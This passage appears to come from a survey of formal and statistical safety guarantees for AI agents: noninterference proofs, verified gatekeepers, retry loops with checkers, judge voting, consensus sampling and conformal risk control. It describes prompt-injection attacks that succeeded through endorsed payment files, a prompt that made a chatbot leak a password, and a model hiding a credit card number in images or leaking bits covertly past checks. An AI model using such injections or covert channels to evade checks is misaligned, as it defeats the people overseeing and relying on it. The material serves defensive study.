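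Debenedetti and colleagues didn't prove a theorem ruling out such leaks, and called a formal treatment a crucial direction for further work. Garby and colleagues provide a formal treatment for LLMbda, a small programming language for writing agents. Its interpreter is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs, and their theorems are about the same program that calls the language model.

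The main theorem concerns *noninterference*. If two runs of the email agent differ only in the untrusted emails, any result without the label "untrusted" must have the same probability in both runs, except that the emails may affect whether a run finishes. A run that a check blocks counts as unfinished. This exception is limited, so if each run has a 2% chance of not finishing, for example, the attacker's choice of emails can change the probability of any trusted result by at most two percentage points.

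The proof compares the real interpreter with an imaginary one that replaces each computation with an empty value as soon as its label becomes untrusted. The imaginary interpreter never uses the emails' contents, so they can't affect its trusted results. It is also at least as likely as the real one to reach each trusted result, because a skipped computation can't get stuck. So if the real interpreter runs on two different sets of emails, the probability of each trusted result in either run is at most its probability in the imaginary interpreter. Those imaginary probabilities add up to at most 1, so the two real runs can differ only by the probability of not finishing.

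A useful agent sometimes has to act on untrusted data, so LLMbda has a command, *endorse*, that relabels a value as trusted. Alice's agent might have a quarantined model sort each email into one of eight categories and then endorse the category. An attacker could influence which category the model picks, which is three bits of information, but couldn't insert text of their own. But *endorse* doesn't require a short list of options, so a plan can also endorse a whole document.

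### What the checks cost

Garby and colleagues wrote an agent called Randori in LLMbda and tested it on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark. They also reran CaMeL on the same 16 tasks. The table shows how many of 48 runs (three per task) each system completed correctly without an attack.

| System | With GPT-5.2 | With MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policy checks off | 32 (66.7%) | 34 (70.8%) |
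| CaMeL, policy checks on | 18 (37.5%) | 18 (37.5%) |
| Randori, endorsement allowed | 36 (75.0%) | 31 (64.6%) |
| Randori, no endorsement | not reported | 26 (54.2%) |

Turning on CaMeL's policy checks roughly halved the number of completed tasks, but *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. Some of the difference may be because the banking tasks are only one part of AgentDojo and often require the agent to move money based on a document.

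The estimates are also rough because they come from 16 tasks. For GPT-5.2, the 95% intervals are 37.5% ± 26.6 points with the checks and 66.7% ± 23.4 points without them, so they overlap. But the drop appeared with both models, and Garby and colleagues cite a similar result from another team. TypeGuard, which enforces comparable rules, completed 15 of 21 workplace-chat tasks without its policies and 8 with them. CaMeL completed 7 with its policies.

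*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts that CaMeL will reduce task completion less as models get better at planning and writing code. Better plans should help when a task failed because of a bad plan, but not when the policy forbids the task. TypeGuard's developers observed that many of the benchmark's tasks need data to flow in ways that no secure policy would allow. This probably explains why CaMeL completed exactly 18 runs with each model.

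Randori enforces only a subset of CaMeL's policies, and its planning model may endorse untrusted data when a task seems to need it, so its better results don't show that a proof provides security without reducing task completion. Without endorsement, Randori completed 26 runs instead of 31 with MiMo-v2.5, and 30 instead of 36 with a third model, Qwen3.7-plus.

### How two attacks succeeded despite the proof

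Garby and colleagues tried nine attacks on each of the 16 tasks, three times with each of three models. Randori resisted all but two of these 1,296 attempts. Both failures involved the same task and attack. The user had asked the agent to read a text file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file with a false payment request.

The proof is still correct. Before it read the file, the planning model wrote a program that endorsed the file's contents, so the interpreter treated the payment details as trusted. The theorem protects trusted results from untrusted data only in programs that don't endorse data. A second theorem covers programs that do, but it guarantees only that endorsement can't leak secrets, and the false payment leaked none. Without endorsement, the interpreter blocked the attack, but it also blocked the legitimate version of the task.

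Alice would face the same problem if she told her agent to make any payment requested in the supplier's latest email. She would be giving the email's author control over the payment, and no label can show whether the request is honest. Debenedetti and colleagues saw the same kind of failure when they tested CaMeL, but did not count it among the attacks CaMeL is meant to stop.

The average failure rate was 0.15% (two of 1,296 runs), but both failures came from the same combination, in which the attack succeeded in two of the three runs with GPT-5.2. In about two-thirds of the combinations, the attack needed a tool call that a legitimate plan for the task would never contain, so it would usually have failed even without labels.

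Even separating planning from reading can fail to protect an agent when the user's request is broad enough. With its policy checks off, CaMeL twice failed to stop attacks that its design should have prevented. The user had asked it to follow a file's instructions precisely, so the planning model wrote a program that could call any tool the file named. The attacker's text then determined what the agent did, although the planning model had never read it.

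LLMbda's guarantee also depends on people labeling every data source correctly and putting a check in front of every sensitive tool. If Alice's developer labels a shared folder as trusted when outsiders can write to it, the theorem still holds, but it no longer protects her from those outsiders.

### From safe actions to safe consequences

The rules so far are about what an agent does, such as which address it writes to and where its data came from. Alice may care more about consequences, for instance whether her emails mislead a customer. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a way to extend proofs to consequences. Their framework has three parts:

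- A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

A monitor for Alice's agent is a very small version of this. Its world model records who is on each mailing list, its specification is that no confidential file may reach an outsider, and verification takes a few comparisons. "No email may cause a customer to lose money" is a much harder specification, because the world model would have to predict what customers do after reading an email.

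The proposal doesn't always promise zero risk. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, written by one of the proposal's co-authors, explains that a proof could instead establish an upper bound on a probability, such as at most a 1% chance that part of a machine exceeds 15°C.

The main objection is that nobody has the world models and specifications needed to address the most serious risks. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and so only to simplified descriptions of the world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but it covered only faults in the software. According to an analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the failure risk on Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk.

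Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, also argues that the framework moves the problem without solving it, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong. Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that any specification of an ambiguous concept such as harm is necessarily incomplete.

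The co-author replies that a world model can be useful without being precise, as long as it errs on the safe side. If a model correctly predicts that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, a proof can use that bound without the exact temperature. Specifications can also be narrow, listing only the states that a system must not enter. In some systems the verifier needs to prove only that a simpler backup controller could still take over safely, and it can repeat that proof every few steps. The co-author adds that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that in this one they are at least written down for others to examine.

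The two sides disagree most clearly about machines that make DNA. Dickson argues that predicting precisely whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating a human body for years. The co-author answers that a cautious check would require much less. It would compare every protein of the virus with every protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair might let it into a cell. This check would also reject some useful gene therapies, so it would be a sound filter but not an exact one.

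The reply addresses the demand for a full simulation, but it also replaces "harmless" with the narrower property "cannot enter human cells". The proposed check doesn't cover another route to harm that Dickson had already mentioned, in which someone uses a gene-editing tool to insert a sequence directly into a cell's DNA. The co-author also concedes that the wider defence built on this check is too hard for current technology.

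There is less disagreement about open-ended conversation. The co-author accepts that the approach doesn't suit chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety, and recommends it for systems that scientists understand well, such as power grids and supply chains. The co-author also presents it as a way to use AI systems that might manipulate the people they talk to. A reader commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone could build a cautious model of human psychology for that purpose. One possible answer is to keep such a system out of conversations and let it return only solutions that a verifier can check. If a proof shows that a problem has exactly one acceptable solution, the system can choose only whether to give it, which leaves almost no room for a hidden message. Alice's agent can't work this way, because there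 are many acceptable ways to write an email.

### The programme in 2026

The largest test of these ideas in the sources is *Safeguarded AI*, a programme with £59 million from the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple was its first director. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in critical industries under mathematical guarantees. Its founders hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

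ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) announced that the programme would no longer fund a team to develop specialised AI for this work, because Dalrymple expected general models to acquire most of the necessary skills. Nora Ammann, who has succeeded Dalrymple as the programme's director, reports in its revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that £18 million moved from that work to tools for modelling and proof. She also writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

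ARIA also cancelled a planned funding call for physical systems and made cybersecurity the first application area. A call that ran until 1 July 2026 invited teams to build and verify security-critical components, or to try to break them. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

The programme now has the more modest aim of using AI to prove that software is correct. This is easier than proving that an AI's actions have safe consequences, because software can have a precise specification and needs only a small world model. In an earlier American programme, verified components such as the seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, already withstood sustained attacks by testers on real machines, including a helicopter with people on board. The same methods could verify the monitor that Alice's agent depends on.

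Even if proofs become easier to produce, people will still have to decide what to prove. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them. Part of the programme therefore develops tools that help people examine a specification, for example by showing them unexpected cases it would allow.

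## Generating, checking and trying again

Exact filters and proofs need a precise policy, and many rules don't have one. Developers often enforce such rules with an imperfect checker, and let the model try again whenever an answer fails:

1. The model writes a candidate answer.
2. A checker accepts or rejects it. The checker may be a set of software tests, a classifier, a second language model or a program that verifies proofs.
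3. If the checker accepts the answer, the system releases it. Otherwise the model writes a new one.
4. After a set number of rejections the system abstains, which means that it gives no answer or passes the case to a person.

Loops like this are common. *FUSE* (2026) notes that researchers credit much of AI's gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad to a similar method, in which a checker picks the best of many answers. Developers also use checkers this way to choose training data.

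### What retrying does to the violation rate

Suppose a company's chatbot has access to a staff password and must not reveal anything about it. A word search would catch the password itself but miss a hint such as "it starts with C", so a second language model checks each reply. Let p be the probability that the chatbot's reply to a given prompt is a violation. The checker's miss rate, m, is the probability that it accepts a violation, and its false-alarm rate, f, is the probability that it rejects a permitted reply.

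On any one try, the system releases a violation with probability pm and a permitted reply with probability (1 − p)(1 − f). The share of released replies that are violations is therefore

pm / (pm + (1 − p)(1 − f)).

If the tries are independent, this share is the same on every try, so retrying doesn't lower it. With a sound checker, m is zero, so the share is zero however many times the model tries.

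The formula is easier to use as odds. The odds that a released reply is a violation are

p/(1 − p) × m/(1 − f).

If the checker misses 2% of violations (m = 0.02) and wrongly rejects 10% of acceptable replies (f = 0.10), it divides the odds that a reply is a violation by 45. On an ordinary prompt, where the model violates the rule with probability p = 0.05, the odds fall from 1:19 to 1:855, so about 0.12% of released replies are violations. If an attacker finds a prompt with p = 0.9, the odds fall from 9:1 to only 1:5, and 16.7% of released replies are violations.

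On a single try, though, the checker rejects 89.2% of the replies to the attacker's prompt, so very little gets out. Retrying removes that protection:

| Tries allowed (p = 0.9) | Violation released | Permitted reply released | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 9.0% | 89.2% |
| 3 | 4.8% | 24.2% | 71.0% |
| 10 | 11.4% | 56.8% | 31.9% |
| No limit | 16.7% | 83.3% | 0% |

A run of rejections suggests that something is wrong with the prompt. If 1% of prompts are like the attacker's and the rest are ordinary, three rejections in a row raise the probability that a prompt is like the attacker's to 71%, so a system that keeps trying after that is mostly helping attackers.

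In this example, a cap on tries can lower the violation rate while leaving few prompts unanswered. With one try per prompt, 0.14% of released replies are violations, but 15% of prompts get no reply. With no limit, every prompt gets a reply, but the violation rate doubles to 0.28%. A cap of three tries gives a rate of 0.17% and leaves only 1% of prompts unanswered. Because an attacker can send the same prompt many times, the cap has to apply per user as well as per prompt.

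### Tests on programs

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) gave the first clear statement of this limit in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They asked whether a weak model could match a strong one by writing programs until one passed the tests. They used the tests that come with HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks, as the checker. They then used extended versions of both collections, with many more tests, to find which of the accepted programs were correct. One accepted program was supposed to pick out the positive numbers in a list, but it also cut off their decimals. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

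The weaker the model, the larger the share of its accepted programs that were wrong. For several models, accepted programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempts, so those models could not match GPT-4o's first-attempt accuracy however many times they retried.

Their figures for Llama 3.1 8B show how the errors build up. They classed 58% of HumanEval tasks as easy for the model, with 87% of its programs correct, and 42% as hard, with 13% correct. The tests accepted every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. With these values, the tests accept a correct program on the first try for 56% of tasks and a wrong one for 11%. Unlimited tries raise those figures to 72% and 28%. The model solves the easy tasks almost at once, so later tries go mostly to hard tasks, and from the third try on, an accepted program is more likely to be wrong than correct.

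The best number of tries therefore depends on how much a wrong program costs. With the same figures, the company should stop after two tries if a wrong program costs as much as a correct one is worth. If a wrong program costs more than about five times as much, the company shouldn't use the model for this work at all. In experiments with four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models, Stroebl and colleagues found that five tries or fewer were best when a wrong program cost four times what a correct one was worth, even if computing was free.

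They exempt proof checkers, which accept only correct proofs. If such a checker sometimes rejects a good proof, the model can simply write another.

In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) derives the same ceiling and tests it on seven benchmarks. On HumanEval, the original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. Iyengar presents this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues' 2024 result, but the two papers measured different things. Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of accepted programs that were wrong, which was higher for weak models, while Iyengar measured m, the share of wrong programs that the tests accepted, which was higher for strong models.

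Both can be true, because weak models write many more wrong programs. If a weak model is wrong 90% of the time and m is 1.5%, about 12% of its accepted programs are wrong. If a strong model is wrong 10% of the time and m is 31%, about 3% are. But a developer who uses a stronger model with an old checker can't assume m has stayed the same. A strong model's mistakes are probably subtler, and they get past simple tests more often.

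Most of Iyengar's data come from models of GPT-4o's generation or older. *SWE-World* (2026) reports a more recent test of an agent that repairs real software, which fixed 55.0% of the problems with one attempt at each. When a checker picked the best of eight attempts, the figure rose to 68.2% with the project's own checker, but only to 59.4% and 59.6% with two others. One of those two checkers stopped helping after about five attempts. The value of extra attempts depended mostly on the checker, as the formula implies.

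These checkers rank the candidates instead of accepting or rejecting each one. A system that always releases the top-ranked candidate never abstains, so if all eight are violations, it releases a violation. Developers can fix this by requiring a minimum score, which they can set by calibrating on labelled examples. When there is no second attempt, however, a minimum score can reduce the number of problems solved. In Iyengar's data, requiring a score of at least 0.5 cut the share of problems that another software agent solved with one attempt from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the checker also rejected correct repairs.

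Wrong answers that pass can also end up in training data. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) points out that if developers generate very many solutions to a hard problem and train on whatever passes, rare false passes are more likely to get in. Stroebl and colleagues warn that a model trained on an imperfect checker's results may learn to exploit the checker's weaknesses.

### Letting several checkers vote

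Retrying does not change m/(1 − f), so lowering the violation rate requires a better checker. Watts and Sokol, in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, build one by having the same language model check each reply several times. Its answers vary from one call to the next, so each call can count as a vote. The system releases a reply if at least k of n votes are in favor, and otherwise the chatbot writes a new one.

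They tested this on the password problem. One prompt got GPT-3.5 to reveal something about the password in 11 of 50 replies, or 22%. A single checker approved 18.4% of those leaks and 95.3% of the harmless replies. If the votes are independent, and every leak is equally likely to win a vote, the binomial formula gives the error rates for a group:

| Rule | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
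| One checker | 18.4% | 4.7% |
| At least three approvals out of six | 8.0% | below 0.01% |
| At least four approvals out of six | 1.3% | 0.2% |

Both error rates fall, which a single checker can't achieve by being stricter.

In the experiment, 32 of 1,000 released replies were leaks (3.2%, 95% interval 2.3% to 4.5%). The simple formula had predicted 2.2%, and a more careful estimate, which gives each sampled reply its own approval rate, had predicted 4.2%. In a second test, GPT-4o-mini solved a maths problem, and the user then told it that a wrong answer was right. Its final answer was wrong 62% of the time without checkers and 15.6% of the time with them, at 6.6 times the cost.

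The published description of these tests gives the rule for accepting a reply as four approvals out of six, but the predictions match a rule that needs only three. In an earlier version of the paper, Watts and Sokol (2024) rejected a reply at four disapprovals, so three approvals were enough to accept it. By the simple formula, requiring four approvals would have reduced password leaks to about 0.35%.

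Watts and Sokol also estimate that enough checkers could cut the failure rate to one in a trillion, at about 160 times the cost of an unchecked reply on the password task and 109 times on the maths task. Their data can't support a figure that small. Suppose one leak in 1,000 is worded so that every checker approves it. A sample of 11 leaks would almost certainly contain no such leak, yet no number of checkers could bring the violation rate below about 0.03%, which is 280 million times one in a trillion. Watts and Sokol do advise anyone with a high-stakes application to run their own tests first.

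### When the checkers share a blind spot

Watts and Sokol prove that the method's failure rate falls exponentially as spending rises, provided that the reply with the highest approval rate is safe. They concede that nobody can be sure of this when there are so many possible replies. If that reply is a violation, adding voters and raising the threshold increases the failure rate, because the violation survives more often than any other reply.

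Using different models as checkers seems like an obvious remedy, but they tend to make the same mistakes. Researchers measure this with the average correlation ρ between the errors of two checkers. By a standard formula, n checkers then carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. However large n gets, this never exceeds 1/ρ.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one if their errors had been independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% under independence. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer and deliberately included items that people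 disagree about, so some of the answers counted as errors may be reasonable readings.

Strong judges have this problem too. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two answers was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, so the three provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. On a set of answer pairs about safety, their majority vote was right 68.0% of the time, slightly less often than the average single judge (71%).

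Hossain and colleagues found much less correlation between strong models and small open ones. Mixing six strong judges with five small ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed group's majority vote was right on 91.5% of the general pairs, compared with 93.3% for the three strong models alone. The small models were more independent partly because they made more mistakes of their own.

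Extra votes can make a check less reliable when violations fool most of the judges. Iyengar compared a single vote with the majority of nine, drawing votes from a pool of eight judges. On MATH-500, a set of maths problems, a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of the eight judges. Nine votes raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of correct ones from 93.1% to 95.5%, so m/(1 − f) got slightly worse. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, nine votes cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and accepted a few more correct ones. A majority vote makes the judges' most common verdict more likely to prevail, whether or not it is right, so a developer needs labelled violations to find out whether extra votes will help.

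### Consensus sampling

Voting can't help if no checker can see the harm. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) addresses this kind of harm, such as a secret message hidden in an image or a security hole planted in a long program. Its method compares how likely several models were to produce an answer, without inspecting the answer itself.

The method needs k models and a number s of them that the user believes to be safe, though the user needn't know which ones. For each prompt, it works as follows:

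1. Pick one of the k models at random and have it write an answer.
2. Ask every model how probable that answer was.
3. Release the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these numbers divided by the average of all k.
4. Otherwise start again, and abstain after R rounds.

Suppose two of three models are safe. If the three models' probabilities for an answer are 0.008, 0.010 and 0.012, the average of the two smallest is 0.009 and the overall average is 0.010, so the method releases the answer 90% of the time it is generated. But if the unsafe model writes a particular program with a hidden flaw with probability 0.3, and the safe models would each write it with probability 0.0001, the method releases that program only about 0.1% of the time it is generated.

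In any round, the chance of drawing a particular answer is the average of the probabilities the k models assign to it. Multiplying this by the release probability gives the chance of drawing and releasing that answer, which is the average of the s smallest probabilities. That can't be more than the average over the s safe models, whatever probabilities the others assign. Adding up over all harmful answers and all R rounds gives the guarantee that the risk is at most R times the average risk of the safest s models, and this holds without a definition of "harmful". If two of three models each have a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer and R is 10, the risk is at most one in 100,000, even if the third model is malicious.

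As in the ordinary loop, more rounds make abstention rarer without changing the mix of answers the method returns. The abstention rate depends on *overlap*, the extent to which the safe models give the same answers similar probabilities. Overlap runs from 0 to 1, and two identical models have an overlap of 1. With three models, two of which are safe and overlap by 0.2, the method abstains on at most 0.9^R of prompts after R rounds. That is 35% after ten rounds and 1% after 44.

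Kalai and colleagues tested the method on images from Janus-Pro-7B, an open model. Two sources were the ordinary model, and a third hid a fictitious credit card number in each picture. Choosing a source at random would release a hidden number a third of the time. Over 30 prompts, consensus sampling never released one, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one round to zero with four. This was an easy case because the two ordinary sources had identical output distributions and the third gave all its probability to its own picture.

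The method is much harder to use with independent models that write long texts. Small differences in habit, such as punctuation, can add up until two safe models almost never give the same long answer similar probabilities. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which even models trained by the same method overlapped very little, and call this a crucial limitation. The method works better for short, constrained answers, such as a decision on whether to pay an invoice. It also requires every model to report the probability of any given text, which a commercial supplier may not allow.

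The guarantee depends on how safe the s safe models are. An attacker who plants a hidden trigger in one of three models gains little, because the other two don't respond to it. But some prompts get past the safety training of many models at once, which may leave fewer than two safe models. Risks also accumulate over repeated use. A dishonest model can secretly leak at most log₂(R + 1) bits per answer, or two bits when R is 3, but many answers together could reveal a long secret.

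### A version that always answers

A follow-up from December 2025, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), removes abstention. If all R rounds fail, its method goes back to the rejected answers, shortlists those that came closest to release, and releases the one to which the most confident models gave the highest combined probability. This adds a term to the risk bound:

R × (average risk of the safe models) + (1 − Z)^R × ρ.

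Here Z is the chance that a single round releases an answer, and ρ is now the chance that the forced choice is harmful. The paper treats the new term as negligible because (1 − Z)^R shrinks quickly as R grows, which is true only if the models overlap. If they hardly overlap, Z is close to zero, nearly every answer is a forced choice, and the bound guarantees almost nothing.

The experiments suggest that this matters. They used simulated groups of models, and the results when unsafe models were in the minority were:

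| Outcome | Consensus sampling | Follow-up method |
|---|---|---|
| Answer from a safe model | 20.4% | 82.9% |
| Answer from an unsafe model | 7.8% | 17.1% |
| No answer | 71.8% | 0% |

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* describes the change as a large gain in safety, because it counts every abstention as a failure. The share of released answers that came from unsafe models fell from 28% to 17%, but the share of all prompts that got an answer from an unsafe model more than doubled. These figures are based on which model wrote each answer, and an unsafe model can write a harmless one. For a chatbot that must always answer, the follow-up may be the better choice. If a person can take over whenever the system abstains, as with a doubtful payment, the original method may be better because it releases fewer answers from unsafe models.

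## Conformal guarantees on the error rate

A checker that scores outputs needs a threshold, and developers often pick one by feel. But nothing ensures that 90% of the outputs scored at 0.9 are acceptable. *Conformal* methods, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing in the late 1990s, set the threshold from labelled examples, with a proven bound on how often the system will err. The bound holds for any model and any scoring method, though a poor scoring method makes the system withhold more outputs.

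### Choosing a threshold by rank

The original method, *conformal prediction*, returns a set of possible answers instead of one. Suppose the payment agent has to work out which of forty approved suppliers sent an invoice. A model gives each supplier a misfit score, which is low if the name, address and bank details match. The company then does the following:

1. It collects 99 past invoices and labels each with the right supplier. This is the *calibration set*.
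2. It notes the misfit score of the right supplier on each invoice, sorts the 99 scores, and takes the 90th smallest as the threshold.
3. For each new invoice, it lists every supplier whose misfit score is at or below the threshold. If the list has one name, the agent goes ahead. Otherwise a clerk decides.

The list has at least a 90% probability of containing the right supplier. The proof assumes *exchangeability*, which means that shuffling the old and new invoices together would not change their joint distribution. The right supplier's score on the new invoice is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the first 90. With n examples and a *target risk* of α, the threshold is the score in place (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

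The 90% applies to all invoices together. It doesn't mean that the agent is right 90% of the time when the list has a single name, which is when nobody checks its choice.

### Controlling the average loss

Conformal prediction produces a list that should contain the right answer, but many safety rules don't fit that form. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to any loss between 0 and 1 that never rises as the threshold tightens. The loss can be either 0 or 1, or it can be a fraction, such as the share of a tumour that a model fails to outline.

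For the payment agent, a checker could score each draft payment, giving high scores to drafts that seem to obey the rules. The system releases a draft if its score reaches the threshold λ, and otherwise abstains and passes the draft to a clerk. The loss is 1 if the system releases a payment that breaks a rule and 0 otherwise, so raising λ never increases the loss on any draft.

Let R(λ) be the average loss on the n calibration examples at threshold λ. The rule is to choose the loosest threshold for which

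n/(n + 1) × R(λ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α.

If the system would release k bad payments from the calibration set, the left side is (k + 1)/(n + 1). With 999 examples and a target of 1%, k can be at most nine. The company therefore finds the tenth-highest score among the bad drafts, say 0.82, and sets the threshold just above it.

The added 1/(n + 1) treats the next payment as if it were certain to be bad. Even if the agent makes no mistakes on 999 examples, so that k is zero, the left side is 1/1,000, and the company can't certify a lower error rate. If it asks for one in ten thousand, no threshold satisfies the rule, and the system has to use its strictest setting and send every payment to the clerk.

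The proof starts with the case where the company already knows the loss on the next payment and chooses a threshold that keeps the average loss over all n + 1 cases at or below α. Under exchangeability, the next payment is equally likely to be any of those cases, so its expected loss at this threshold is at most α. The real rule uses the largest possible loss in place of the unknown one, so its threshold is at least as strict. Since a stricter threshold never raises the loss, the expected loss under the real rule is also at most α. Angelopoulos and colleagues also show that, for independent examples and a loss without sudden jumps at fixed thresholds, the expected loss is at least α − 2/(n + 1), so the rule isn't much stricter than necessary.

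The proof fails if tightening the threshold can raise the loss, as it can when the loss is the error rate among *released* outputs. If a system releases ten payments and the only bad one has the highest score, the error rate is 10%, but raising the threshold until only two payments remain makes it 50%. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the rule can then miss its target by almost any amount. They fix this by replacing each loss with the highest value it takes at that threshold or any stricter one, which restores the guarantee but can force a much stricter threshold. Two later papers relax the condition on the loss. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) gives guarantees when the calibration set is large compared with the number of candidate thresholds. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) gives them for procedures whose choice of threshold changes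 little when one example changes.

### A bound on the average and a bound with confidence

The guarantee so far holds on average over both the next payment and the calibration set. A company has only one calibration set, and an unlucky one gives a threshold that is too loose. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) stresses that the true error rate for any one calibration set will be somewhat above or below the target.

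The spread depends on the number of examples. According to *Conformal inference for cell type annotation with graph-structured constraints* (2024), with 1,000 examples and a target of 90% correct, the true rate is between 88% and 92% for about 96% of calibration sets. The spread is larger relative to the target when the target risk is lower. If the company lets nine bad payments through out of 999, and its examples are independent, the true rate has about a 46% chance of exceeding 1%.

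An experiment with medical images shows the same spread. Angelopoulos and colleagues used 1,000 images to calibrate a model that outlines polyps in the gut, so that it would miss at most 10% of each polyp on average. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the model missed 9.87% on average, as the theorem predicts. But the standard deviation was 1.14 percentage points, so many of the splits must have gone over 10%.

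A stronger kind of guarantee limits the chance of an unlucky calibration set. It promises that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration set, the true rate is at most α. With independent examples, the company can use an exact binomial bound, which is stricter:

| With 999 calibration examples | Bound on the average | Bound with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Bad payments it may let through at a 1% target | 9 | 4 |
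| Lowest rate it can certify if it sees no bad payments | 0.1% | 0.3% |

The second column is more useful to a company that will calibrate once and then send thousands of payments. The first column suits someone who recalibrates often, because the lucky and unlucky thresholds then average out.

### What neither bound promises

Both bounds describe a stream of cases and don't give the probability that the system is wrong about a particular prompt. A smudged handwritten invoice and a printed one from a regular supplier get the same 1% bound, although their real risks may differ a hundredfold.

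The bounds don't hold for each group either. Like an average over test scenarios, an overall error rate of 1% can include a 20% rate in a group that makes up 5% of the invoices. A company can calibrate each group separately, but it then needs enough labelled examples for each one.

Errors in the labels carry over to the guarantee. If the accountants who label the calibration set overlook half of the bad payments at random, a certified error rate of 1% can mean a true rate of 2%. It's worse if they overlook the same bad payments as the checker, because calibration then doesn't reveal the problem. *Towards Statistical Verification for Trustworthy AI* warns of a related failure in systems that use other models' judgements as labels. Those judgements can introduce dependencies between examples, which the proofs assume are absent, so a system can appear certified while it violates its constraints.

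In the payment example, the 1% is a share of all payments, including those that go to the clerk. If the system releases only a tenth of all payments, up to 10% of the ones it releases could be bad.

### The abstention floor

Most users care about the error rate among the outputs they receive. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) asks how much a system must withhold to bring that rate down to α. Let μ be the *base risk*, the average loss if the system releases everything, and let p be the share of outputs it releases.

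The base risk has two parts. The released outputs contribute at most αp, because their average loss is at most α. The withheld outputs contribute at most 1 − p, because no loss exceeds 1. Therefore

μ ≤ αp + (1 − p).

Rearranging gives p ≤ (1 − μ)/(1 − α), so the share that the system withholds is at least

(μ − α)/(1 − α).

Kotte's main example is a model with 72 billion parameters that extracts the names of people, places and organisations from news articles. The loss is one minus the F1 score, a standard measure that penalises both missed names and false ones. The model's average loss is 0.24, and to reduce it to 0.10 among released outputs, the system must withhold at least 0.14/0.90, or 15.6%, of its outputs. A model with 3 billion parameters has an average loss of 0.42 on the same task, so the system must withhold at least 35.6%.

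No statistical method can withhold less than this minimum, and a real system will usually withhold more, because the 15.6% assumes that every withheld output is completely wrong and that the checker can identify all of them. Kotte had only two scores for the 72B model, both based on the probabilities that the model assigns to its own words. Averaged over the models tested, these scores rated a good extraction above a bad one about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If a score carries no information about quality, the released outputs are as bad as the withheld ones, and the system can meet the target only by releasing nothing.

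The floor is lower if the target is a share of all cases, as in the payment example. By the same argument, it is then μ − α, or 14% for the 72B model. The difference is small here, but it grows when a system withholds most of its outputs.

The floor gives developers a cheap first test. They can measure μ on a sample and see whether the target is realistic before they calibrate anything. Kotte's averages over five smaller models show how much this varies between tasks:

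| Task | Base risk | Minimum share withheld for a 10% target |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting fields into a fixed format (JSON) | 3.3% | 0% |
| Multiple-choice questions in the humanities | 33.3% | 25.9% |
| Names in news articles | 35.6% | 28.4% |
| Trivia questions | 44.1% | 37.9% |
| Questions that people typed into Google | 80.4% | 78.2% |

### How many systems earned a certificate

Kotte then tried to certify 716 configurations across six open-weight models and eight datasets. Each configuration combined a model, a dataset, a score and a target risk of at most 20%. A certificate meant that, with 90% confidence, the average loss among released outputs was within the target.

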